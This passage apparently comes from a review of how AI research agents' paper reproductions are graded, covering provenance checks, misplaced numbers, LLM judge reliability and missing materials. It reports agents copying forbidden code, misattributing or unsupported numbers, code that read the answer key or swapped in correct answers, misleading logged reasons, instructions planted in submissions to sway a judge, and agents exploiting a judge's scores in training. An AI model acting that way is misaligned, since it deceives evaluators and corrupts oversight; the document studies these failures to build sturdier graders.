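Other benchmarks restrict what the agent can access during the run. Qiu and colleagues add PRBench's reference data to the environment only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't copy it. PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code, and Starace and colleagues search the agents' logs for the web addresses of forbidden sources. After reviewing the matches by hand, they disqualified 10 of 646 runs. A rerun would not have caught these, because copied code runs as well as code the agent wrote.

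Even a log that nobody can edit may be incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that the log doesn't record steps taken outside the logged software, such as a manual edit to a file. An agent may also log a tidy reason for a decision it made for a different reason. A missing step matters more than an inaccurate reason when grading a reproduction, because the grader can't trace the number all the way back to the data.

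### Evidence from inside the calculation

A sound calculation must meet conditions that a grader can check without knowing the final answer. Energy should balance, simple cases should match known solutions, units should be consistent, and the result should change less and less as the simulation becomes more precise.

One of PaperBenchX's public tasks requires this kind of evidence in advance. The agent simulates a diffraction grating, a stack of transparent layers with narrow slots cut through it. The layers briefly trap light at certain wavelengths, which creates sharp features called resonances in the reflected spectrum. The task specification requires the agent to simulate gratings with four different slot widths and a stack with no slots, and to keep several kinds of records.

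| Required evidence | What a grader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own logs and spectra | Each version of the grating really went through the simulator |
| Power flowing in and out | Transparent layers absorb no light, so the reflected and transmitted shares should add up to 1 |
| The uncut stack | Flat layers have a textbook solution, and resonances that depend on the slots should disappear |
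| Each resonance measured in two ways | The two measurements agree |
| Repeat runs at higher precision | The result stops changing |

The two measurements of a resonance are linked by a simple formula. If a resonance has frequency f and width Δf in the spectrum, its quality factor, which describes how well it traps light, is

Q = f/Δf.

The energy of the trapped light also falls over time as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the decay time, and the same quality factor is

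Q = 2πfτ.

A resonance at 200 terahertz with a width of 0.2 terahertz has a Q of 1,000, so its decay time should be about 0.8 picoseconds. If the agent's simulation gives a very different decay time, at least one of the measurements is wrong. An agent that invented the peak would also have to invent a matching decay.

The repeat runs show how much error remains. In many simulations, the error shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing cuts it to a quarter. Suppose a resonance appears at 1.5200 micrometres on a coarse grid, 1.5050 at half the spacing and 1.5012 at a quarter. The second change, 0.0038, is about a quarter of the first, 0.0150, as expected. The remaining error is about a third of the last change, or 0.0013 micrometres, which a grader can compare with the tolerance. If the changes don't shrink, the result may match the published value only because of the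 chosen grid spacing.

The specification also gives the agent an honest alternative to a fallback answer when a measurement fails. If a resonance is missing or too faint to identify, the agent must report it as unresolved and may not substitute the paper's value.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In a PaperBenchX task on a wideband antenna, Claude Fable 5 simulated all three required versions and produced evidence of reciprocity, meaning that a signal passes equally well between two ports in either direction. But it failed to reproduce the main result, the antenna's response across the frequency range, and scored 28.9%. Reciprocity holds for almost any ordinary antenna, so it is poor evidence that the agent modeled the right one.

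Intermediate values from the paper are better for that purpose. When successful agents in RECLAIM had to rebuild part of a method, they checked the new part against a number in the paper before starting the expensive run. Small trial runs were much less informative, probably because they mostly show that the code doesn't crash. They appeared in 62% of successful attempts and 49% of failed ones. Designers could therefore ask for one or two of the paper's intermediate values along with the final result.

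### Testing the grader with corrupted submissions

The grading software can also be wrong, so UniPat AI tests it with submissions they have deliberately damaged, paired with valid ones.

| Submission | Correct response |
|---|---|
| One design's output copied into another's results | Reject it, unless the task lets the designs share a calculation |
| An old results file left in the package | Ignore the file |
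| A solver log that is incomplete or reports a failure to converge | Withhold credit for that calculation |
| One corrupted figure panel | Deduct only for the leaves that depend on it |
| An instruction to the judge hidden in a report or log | Keep to the rubric |
| Valid results in a different but documented format | Accept them |

The tests need valid submissions as well as damaged ones, because a grader that rejected everything would pass every test that used only damaged submissions. Valid submissions also show whether a rule is too strict, such as one that rejects a correct result because of its file format.

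A grader that passes these tests may still make mistakes. For example, a grader that misses one kind of damage 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of correctly rejecting 20 out of 20 submissions with that damage (0.86²⁰). Real failed attempts are a good source of new test cases, since agents fail in ways that designers may not expect.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* is the most detailed study of where agents' numbers come from. It examines papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up studies. These papers have no published result to match, but a grader still has to trace each reported number to an experiment, as with a reproduction. The benchmark's release includes the agents' working folders, so the researchers could search the original result files.

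Two members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 had no source. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong thing.

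| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| The proposed method's error | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| The proposed method's accuracy in preparing a quantum state | A run of the baseline |
| An average over three seeds | A single seed, or a different kind of error |
| How many times more operations a quantum circuit needed | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

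The benchmark's own judge had found a similar pattern. It marked 52% of the criteria that compare the paper with the code as failed, but only 1% of the criteria about hardcoded values. One paper listed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another listed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

Searching the agent's files for a reported number rarely catches unsupported numbers. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of them. The researchers also changed reported values slightly to create numbers that were certainly wrong, and 88% of those still matched something in the files.

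The researchers therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on each matching value in the files. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set of words in the label, the score is

s = (number of words in both) / √(number of words in either × number of words in C).

Suppose C has ten words, E has four, and they share three. Together they have eleven different words, so the score is 3/√(11 × 10), or 0.29. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten nearby decoy values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for a reported 0.8749. It certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all the decoys.

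In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a stored value of 0.87487 whose label included the words "half chain entropy". The match passed with a score of 0.38, higher than every decoy. In another, an error of 0.1000 matched 24 stored values, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those (92%) to the right source. Most of this accuracy came from comparing the words. With decoys to guard against coincidence, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%.

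The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two methods work well together. Of 129 results not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the best integrity scores from the benchmark's judge, yet the checker certified just 14% of its numbers. For each submission, the judge applied only two or three criteria about tracing numbers, and the researchers hypothesize that it therefore checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere.

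All of this comes from one benchmark, and the share of misplaced numbers could differ in reproductions. But the same mistakes are plausible there, such as reporting the baseline's accuracy as the new method's. Agents could avoid many of these mistakes by inserting numbers into the report directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them.

### Honest work with poor records

Strict provenance rules can reject good work. *Beyond fabrication* reserved a sample of results for its final test. For every 100 results in that sample, the checker certified about 23, of which about 22 were traceable. Of the 77 it did not certify, about 44 were also traceable. A grader who treated every uncertified number as false would reject about 44 traceable results to catch about 33 untraceable ones.

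The checker missed some sound numbers because they appeared in sentences with several other numbers or had vague labels in the result files. Even a number with no source may be genuine, because an agent can calculate a value while writing and never save it.

Two scores in RECLAIM's rubric could apply to such cases, as Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge. An attempt with too little evidence to grade gets a 1, "unverifiable", while a printed number with no record of a run behind it gets a 0, "disqualified". Both are failures, but only a 0 implies that the agent breached integrity, and missing records alone don't justify that conclusion.

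Graders still have good reason to demand records from agents. A scientist may have lost the logs of a ten-year-old analysis, but an agent's software can save every command automatically with almost no effort. If missing records carried no penalty, an agent that fabricated a number would also score better by keeping none. The demand is fairest when the agent knows about it beforehand, as in the grating task. PaperBenchX also limits the penalty to the leaves that depend on a missing file.

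A clean rerun can resolve many of the doubtful cases, because it needs working code but no records from the original run. Graders could audit every attempt and rerun only those whose records leave the result in doubt. This would give an honest agent with a poor log a second chance, and would take much less computing than rerunning everything. If a rerun is impossible or too expensive, it is fair to grade the number as unverified.

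## How reliable the graders are

An LLM judge often decides whether an agent's records support the number the agent reported, and the judge can be wrong. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, who also make mistakes.

### Programs, people and LLM judges

A program that compares numbers costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same grade. Its mistakes come from the people who set the target. For example, CORE-Bench marked correct answers wrong because its accepted ranges were too narrow.

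Human experts can assess the method and the code as well, but they are slow. Starace and colleagues found that an expert took tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench attempt. In 2025, their LLM judge, using OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per attempt, or $10 if it graded only the code. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, paid experts £150 to rank three or six attempts at a task. Their LLM judge gets ten minutes per attempt.

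| Grader | Cost per attempt | What it can assess | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical check | Almost nothing | The submitted number | Fails correct work if the range is too narrow; passes copied numbers and lucky guesses |
| Human expert | Up to tens of hours | Method, code, records and result | Experts disagree with each other and may miss details in long records |
| LLM judge | Minutes, and up to tens of dollars | The same material as an expert | Passes partly finished work, adds requirements of its own, varies with the model used |

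The low price matters because a benchmark can produce hundreds of attempts. RECLAIM, for example, has 396 runs, and no research group could spend tens of expert hours grading each one.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 attempts, of which 79 are correct reproductions.

| | Correct reproductions | Wrong reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 63 | 37 |
| Judge rejects | 16 | 884 |

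Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, here 63/100, or 63%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, here 63/79, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.70.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.7% in this example, but a judge that rejected everything would still score 92.1%. That judge's F1 would be zero because its recall would be zero.

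Starace and colleagues tested their judge on partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the papers' original code. They compared the judge's grades with human grades on every rubric leaf. The judge reached an F1 of 0.83 with o3-mini, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. With o1, a larger OpenAI model, it reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. They concluded that the o3-mini judge was a reasonable substitute for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert.

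That figure describes verdicts on single leaves, while a PaperBench score averages hundreds of them. Averaging partly cancels random mistakes, but not a bias toward passing leaves that should fail. The judge can't have wrongly passed many Result Match leaves, because agents earned almost no credit on them. It could have wrongly passed far more of the code leaves, which supplied most of the agents' credit.

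### What F1 hides

Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade RECLAIM's 396 runs, one person per run, without seeing the LLM judge's scores. Measured against the human verdicts, the judge's F1 was 0.82 for deciding whether a run had reproduced its target.

Salunkhe and colleagues compare RECLAIM's F1 of 0.82 with PaperBench's 0.83, but the two figures measure different things. RECLAIM's measures verdicts on whole runs, and successful runs are rare. If the human graders accepted about as many runs as the judge did, a judge that picked 73 runs at random would have an F1 of only 0.18, so relative to chance, 0.82 is the more impressive result.

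It still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the 73 reproductions that the judge accepted. If precision was also 0.82, about 13 of them were wrong. But Salunkhe and colleagues report only F1, and the same F1 can come from very different mistakes. Another way to write it is

F1 = 2B / (J + H),

where J is the number of runs the judge accepted, H is the number the human graders accepted, and B is the number both accepted. With J = 73 and F1 = 0.82, all of these outcomes are possible.

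| Runs the human graders accepted | Runs both accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 22 | 0 |
| 73 | 60 | 13 | 13 |
| 105 | 73 | 0 | 32 |

RECLAIM reports an overall success rate of 18% for the agents, but the rate could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 26% by the human graders' standard. Publishing the four counts behind the F1 score would remove this uncertainty.

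F1 also depends on the share of attempts that are correct. The judge in the 1,000-attempt example accepts 80% of correct attempts and rejects 96% of wrong ones. If half the attempts were correct, the same judge would have an F1 of 0.87 instead of 0.70. A judge validated on easy papers may therefore have a lower F1 on hard ones, even if it accepts correct attempts and rejects wrong ones at the same rates.

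### Correcting a reproduction rate

If a benchmark knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the overall success rate. Let p be the true share of correct attempts and q the share that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong attempts that the judge rejects. The accepted attempts are the correct ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it lets through:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

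Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 that accepts 10% of attempts,

p = (0.10 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 = 0.079.

The true rate is 7.9%, so the judge overstates the agent's success rate by about a quarter. For strong agents, the judge understates it. If it accepts 27% of attempts, the corrected rate is 30%. The judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when one attempt in six is correct.

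These are also the acceptance rates of MiniMax-M2.7 (10%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (27%) in RECLAIM. Based on the middle row of the table above, RECLAIM's judge would have a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.96, close to the values in this example. If those values are right, the true gap between the two agents is wider than the gap between their published scores.

When success is rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.96, the weaker agent's corrected rate would fall from 7.9% to 2.8%. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every agent, which may be false if one agent writes more persuasive reports. And it adjusts only the total, so it doesn't identify which accepted reproductions are wrong. People would have to recheck the accepted runs to find out, which is feasible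 when there are only 73.

### How far to trust the human labels

Because only one person graded each run, Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how often two people would have agreed. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the human grader's. The human grader and the judge can also make the same mistake, because they read the same folder of evidence. For example, a log that the agent had altered could mislead both, and the validation would count this as agreement.

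*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) labeled its data more carefully. The researchers collected 2,458 pairs of a rubric criterion and a piece of agent work, either a research report or the record of a coding session. Two groups of people independently decided whether the work in each pair met the criterion. They agreed 90.4% of the time, and the researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

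Peng and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was best on coding, with 89.4%. Measured against the same final answers, the human labels scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. The best LLM judges were therefore about as reliable as a single round of human labelling. But the criteria were relatively clear, because the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

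People agree much less when they judge the overall quality of a reproduction, as the human study by Falck and colleagues shows. Their benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent sees a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one GPU to recreate it. The agent often has to scale the experiment down, so there may be no exact number to match.

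For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric without seeing the original figure. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex coding tool, sees the figure, the agent's code and the full transcript, and can rerun the code. It scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of computing time and scientific integrity, then averages the five scores.

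Falck and colleagues compared this judge with a simpler one that had the same instructions for every task. Nineteen people with or studying for doctorates produced 76 rankings of six attempts each, without knowing which model had made which attempt. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

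| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

Falck and colleagues say their judge has low noise and agrees with human assessment. The table supports the first claim, but the agreement with people is weak. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). Consistency alone is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longest report would be perfectly consistent.

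The ten tasks were also a hard test. The researchers chose the ones on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on typical tasks may be higher. People agreed with each other on only 65% of pairs, so no judge could closely match everyone.

### Planted errors as an answer key

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty in human labels by planting errors themselves and checking whether a model finds them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) does this with economics papers that evaluate public policies. Its benchmark, CRED, is based on a catalogue of errors that such papers can contain.

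AI models have quickly become better at finding errors. About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall was measured on papers with one planted error each. Recall is lower when a paper contains several errors, which is more realistic. The models' stated confidence is also too unreliable to use for deciding when a person can skip the review.

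Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert judge the findings, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure to match the 99% recall. Someone using the newest model to check a reproduction can expect it to catch most isolated errors of the kinds in the catalogue, but can't tell from this result how many of its objections will be mistaken.

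### Mistakes that repeated grading can't fix

The simplest way to make a judge more reliable is to run it several times and take a majority vote. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three votes is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes. The mistakes left after that were ones the judge made every time.

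The judges made two common mistakes: accepting fragments of evidence as if they met the whole criterion, and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were too lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude was strict.

The three models' mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so a panel of different models should catch more errors than repeated votes from one model. Telling a judge to be stricter is less dependable. On coding, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

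Grading several criteria at once saves money but can also reduce accuracy. When Peng and colleagues asked for verdicts on four or five coding criteria together, every model they tested did worse, often by ten points or more. PaperBench's judge avoids this problem by grading each leaf separately, which is one reason it was expensive.

The choice of judge can affect a rating more than the quality of the work does. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes research papers, in which the share of papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on which model judged them.

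Some of this variation may come from known biases. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges prefer long, fluent and confident answers and favour their own text. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work.

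A judge biased towards its own output could distort a benchmark's results if it is related to one of the models it grades. In Replica, GPT-5.5 judges its own attempts and those of Claude Opus 4.8. RECLAIM avoids the most direct form of this problem because its judge is a Claude model and none of its four agents is.

Rubrics written by models add another source of variation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, cites evidence that rubrics differ considerably between models, although each model's own rubrics are consistent. Replica's scores might therefore change if a model other than Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubrics, even with the same judge.

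### Reading the report and running the code

A judge that sees only a written report has to guess whether the work behind it is sound. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind of review, reported in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

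The journal's text-only referees objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their sensitivity was 69% and their specificity was 38%. These add up to 1.06, and objecting at random would average 1, so the reviews barely distinguished broken drafts from corrected ones. The corrected drafts disclosed their weaknesses, but the referees treated these weaknesses as if they were still hidden.

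Testing the criticisms was far more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees had often found something important, but the tests were needed to show which objections were decisive.

Reading code without running it can also expose serious problems. During a pause in the reviews, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, faults that a report could easily have left out.

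Salunkhe and colleagues cite a similar warning about automated reviews of written papers, from a benchmark called MLReplicate. An automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 manuscripts produced by autonomous research systems. Human reviewers then assessed those ten, and in 59% of their reviews they reported that the manuscript contained fabricated or unsupported claims.

Giving a judge tools doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, so they may miss the main advantage of running code, which is finding out whether a claim is true. A better test for reproduction would have the same judge grade the same attempts with and without the ability to run code.

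### Instructions planted in submissions

An LLM judge reads the agent's files as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in them, such as a comment telling it to mark every requirement as met. Hidden instructions don't affect a numerical check. PaperBench's judge may be especially exposed because it receives the submission's README and other documentation for every type of leaf, including those about results.

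There is little evidence about how often instructions planted in a submission would mislead a reproduction grader. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges with adversarial submissions but leave this to future work. *aiXiv* (2025), which describes a publishing platform for AI-written research, compares such platforms on four features, including whether they detect planted instructions. The most direct test is to plant an instruction, as UniPat AI does with PaperBenchX's grader.

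Applying fixed rules to the judge's output protects only partly against planted instructions. RECLAIM's scoring program can lower a score when the judge reports a copied number, but not if a planted instruction has caused the judge to omit it.

### When the judge's score becomes a training reward

Falck and colleagues used their judge to train an agent as well as test it. The agent, Faraday, is a version of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B that directs Codex to write much of its code. In each training step, Faraday makes eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and the judge scores them all. Training makes Faraday more likely to repeat the choices in attempts that scored above the average of the other seven at the same task. For example, an attempt that scores 0.6 when the others average 0.5 gets a positive signal of 0.1.

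Random grading errors matter more in training than in a benchmark, where they partly cancel over many tasks. In training, the judge compares attempts at the same task that may be almost equally good, and a random error can reward the worse one. If one judgment has a random error of 0.1, the average of three independent judgments has an error of about 0.06 (0.1/√3). Falck and colleagues found that three judgments from the rubric judge were as informative as eight from the simpler one. They used one judgment per attempt for the first three quarters of training and three in the last quarter.

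A single score also doesn't show which part of an hour's work was good, so the judge gives each of the agent's turns a weight, and turns with higher weights have more effect on training. The weights are set so that their total across all tokens is the same as if every turn had a weight of 1. For example, if a run has one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300, weights of 2.2 and 0.6 give 2.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 300 = 400. When the researchers removed these weights late in training, the agent's scores collapsed after about 50 steps.

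Consistent errors are the greater danger. A judge that overrates smooth curves would do limited harm in a benchmark, but training on its scores would teach the agent to produce smooth curves. A mistake the judge rarely made during the original validation could become common as the agent learns to exploit it. Falck and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent to make such exploitation harder. The agent can still learn from its scores which features earn high scores, but each task has its own rubric, so a trick that works on one task may fail on another.

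The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks Faraday had trained on and on 60% of new tasks from other sciences. Faraday was trained and evaluated with the same judge, so some of that lead could come from learning the judge's preferences.

Other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In a second human study, Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, or 71%, against 33% by chance. The researchers also read the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. In one, Codex tried to build a neural network by hand after training had failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network as the paper required.

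Faraday's average lead on the new tasks was much smaller, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5, and it only matched Claude on the judge's measure of scientific integrity. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. They suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may give agents less opportunity to exploit the reward than a fixed automatic test would, but they have not established this.

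Anyone training an agent this way should evaluate it with a different judge and have people grade a random sample of attempts from several stages of training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the human grades do not, the agent is learning to satisfy the judge rather than reproduce papers.

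## Grading when data, code or methods are missing

A grader who reads the evidence correctly can still be unfair if the agent lacked something it needed to reproduce the result. The authors may not have released their data, code or trained weights, or the paper may leave out choices that affect the result (underspecification). How much a grader can reasonably expect depends on which of these is missing.

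### What a grader can still demand

| What is missing | What the agent can't do | What a grader can still demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compute any result that depends on the missing file | Evidence that the file is unavailable, and the results that don't depend on it |
| Code | Rerun the authors' program | The target result from a new program, with a tolerance that allows for ordinary programming differences |
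| Trained weights | Test the authors' own model | A newly trained model, its training log, and a score within the normal spread between training runs |
| Details of the method | Know which of several analyses the authors ran | A stated choice for each missing detail, and a result that is correct for those choices |

Missing data is the most serious gap because the target may be impossible to compute. In the other three cases, the agent can still attempt the reproduction but has more ways to fail to match the target.

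A missing file can sometimes be rebuilt from the data that was released. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents rebuild the tables of social science papers from the original data. To decide whether a failure was the agent's fault, they separated source files, such as a survey, from files that the original papers' code creates. If a merged dataset is missing, the agent could have rebuilt it as long as the release includes all the surveys that went into it.

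Missing weights mainly affect how wide the tolerance should be. An agent that has to train its own model will rarely get exactly the authors' score, even if it does everything right. RECLAIM applies its default 5% tolerance whether or not the weights are available. Agents ran a faithful experiment but landed outside the tolerance in 24 of 136 attempts (18%) when they had the authors' weights, and in 37 of 132 (28%) when they had to train the model first. Variation between training runs may explain part of the increase, but Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of agents' mistakes.

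### Leaving papers out

The simplest response is to exclude papers with missing materials, as CORE-Bench does. Salunkhe and colleagues exclude fewer papers, but they still remove any whose data require payment, registration or permission to access. About 5% of the 687 papers they classified had this problem.

Excluding papers with missing materials makes failures easier to interpret, because the agent had everything it needed, but the score then applies only to well-documented papers. Kohler and colleagues began with 109 papers examined by the Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale checks of social science. People had perfectly reproduced 59 of them using the authors' code. Of these, 54 had enough data to attempt at least some results, and 48 had tables that the researchers' software could extract. An agent would probably have a lower success rate on the original 109 papers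 than on those 48.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested agents only on results that came out identical in three manual runs of the original studies' code, apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks. They warn readers not to treat the agents' accuracy as an estimate of how reproducible social science is.

### Supplying processed data

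If the raw data are unavailable or hard to process, designers can give the agent a processed version, such as the cleaned dataset behind the final tables. The agent can then attempt results it could not otherwise compute, and it has fewer steps to get wrong.

When agents receive processed data, the score doesn't cover cleaning, merging or deciding whom to exclude from the sample, where many mistakes happen. Kohler and colleagues therefore give agents the least processed version of the data in each release. A benchmark that has both processed and less processed data could run each task once with each, and the difference between the scores would show how much the early steps lower the score.

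### Grading a smaller experiment

When an agent cannot run the full experiment, a grader can accept a smaller version, as RECLAIM does for every paper. An agent without the authors' largest model can then still attempt the task with a small model.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested whether grading attempts on a shortened experiment gives the same verdict as grading them on the full one. In their benchmark, AutoExperiment, agents fill in missing parts of a program and run it. Some of the experiments involve training a model, so the researchers shortened them by cutting the number of training steps. They graded 92 attempts by GPT-4o on both versions. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one, and about 95% of those that passed the full version also passed the short one.

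This check is good evidence that a short run can reveal whether the code is right. It doesn't show that the short run supports the paper's scientific claim, since a half-trained model may behave differently from a finished one. The check also covers only one model and the easiest version of the task. Designers who shorten an experiment should repeat the check on their own tasks, which requires running the full experiment for only a sample of attempts.

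### RECLAIM's three tiers

Salunkhe and colleagues include papers that lack code or weights, group papers by what their authors released, and report each group separately. Papers in the Run tier have code, data and weights available. Those in the Retrain tier lack weights, so the agent must train the model. Those in the Reimplement tier have public data but no code, so the agent must write it.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) |
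|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |
| All attempts | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

The best agent in each tier reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers, but across all four agents, missing code made a much clearer difference than missing weights. Every agent had its lowest rate in the tier without code. Without weights, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did noticeably worse, and its drop from 14 papers to 9 is small enough to be chance. The other three agents did about as well or slightly better.

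The Run tier isn't easier partly because a large release gives agents more to get wrong. Agents measured the wrong released item in 18 of 136 Run attempts, compared with 9 of 132 in Retrain. In the Reimplement tier, almost half of the attempts (62 of 132) failed because the agent ran the wrong experiment or never checked its rewritten method.

The tiers also contain different papers, so missing materials may not explain the whole gap. The researchers estimate that the average target needs 4 GPU-hours in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Agents did worse on experiments that need more computing, whatever the authors had released. Only one of the 48 attempts at the group of experiments needing the most computing succeeded. Agents used only 6% of the computing time they had for these papers, so Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that the papers are more complex.

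Reporting the tiers separately lets readers work out a rate for a different mix of papers. The benchmark has almost equal numbers in each tier, but the conference doesn't. Among the 687 classified papers, 33% fell in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. With those weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate would be

(0.33 × 41.2 + 0.44 × 27.3 + 0.13 × 12.1) / 0.90 = 30%,

compared with 27% on the benchmark itself. If the benchmark had included only papers with complete releases, like most of its predecessors, the same agent would have scored 41%.

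### Removing code on purpose

AutoExperiment removes code from papers that have it, which avoids comparing different papers. Kim and colleagues took the repositories of four machine learning papers that other researchers had already reproduced, and identified 85 functions (self-contained blocks of code, 26 lines long on average) that the experiments need. In each task, they delete one to five of these functions. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs each experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed.

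To pass, an agent must match every test result within 5%. The target is the output of the complete original code, not the number in the paper, so the agent isn't penalised if the two differ.

| Model | One function removed | Two functions removed | Expected with two if each is an independent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
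| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

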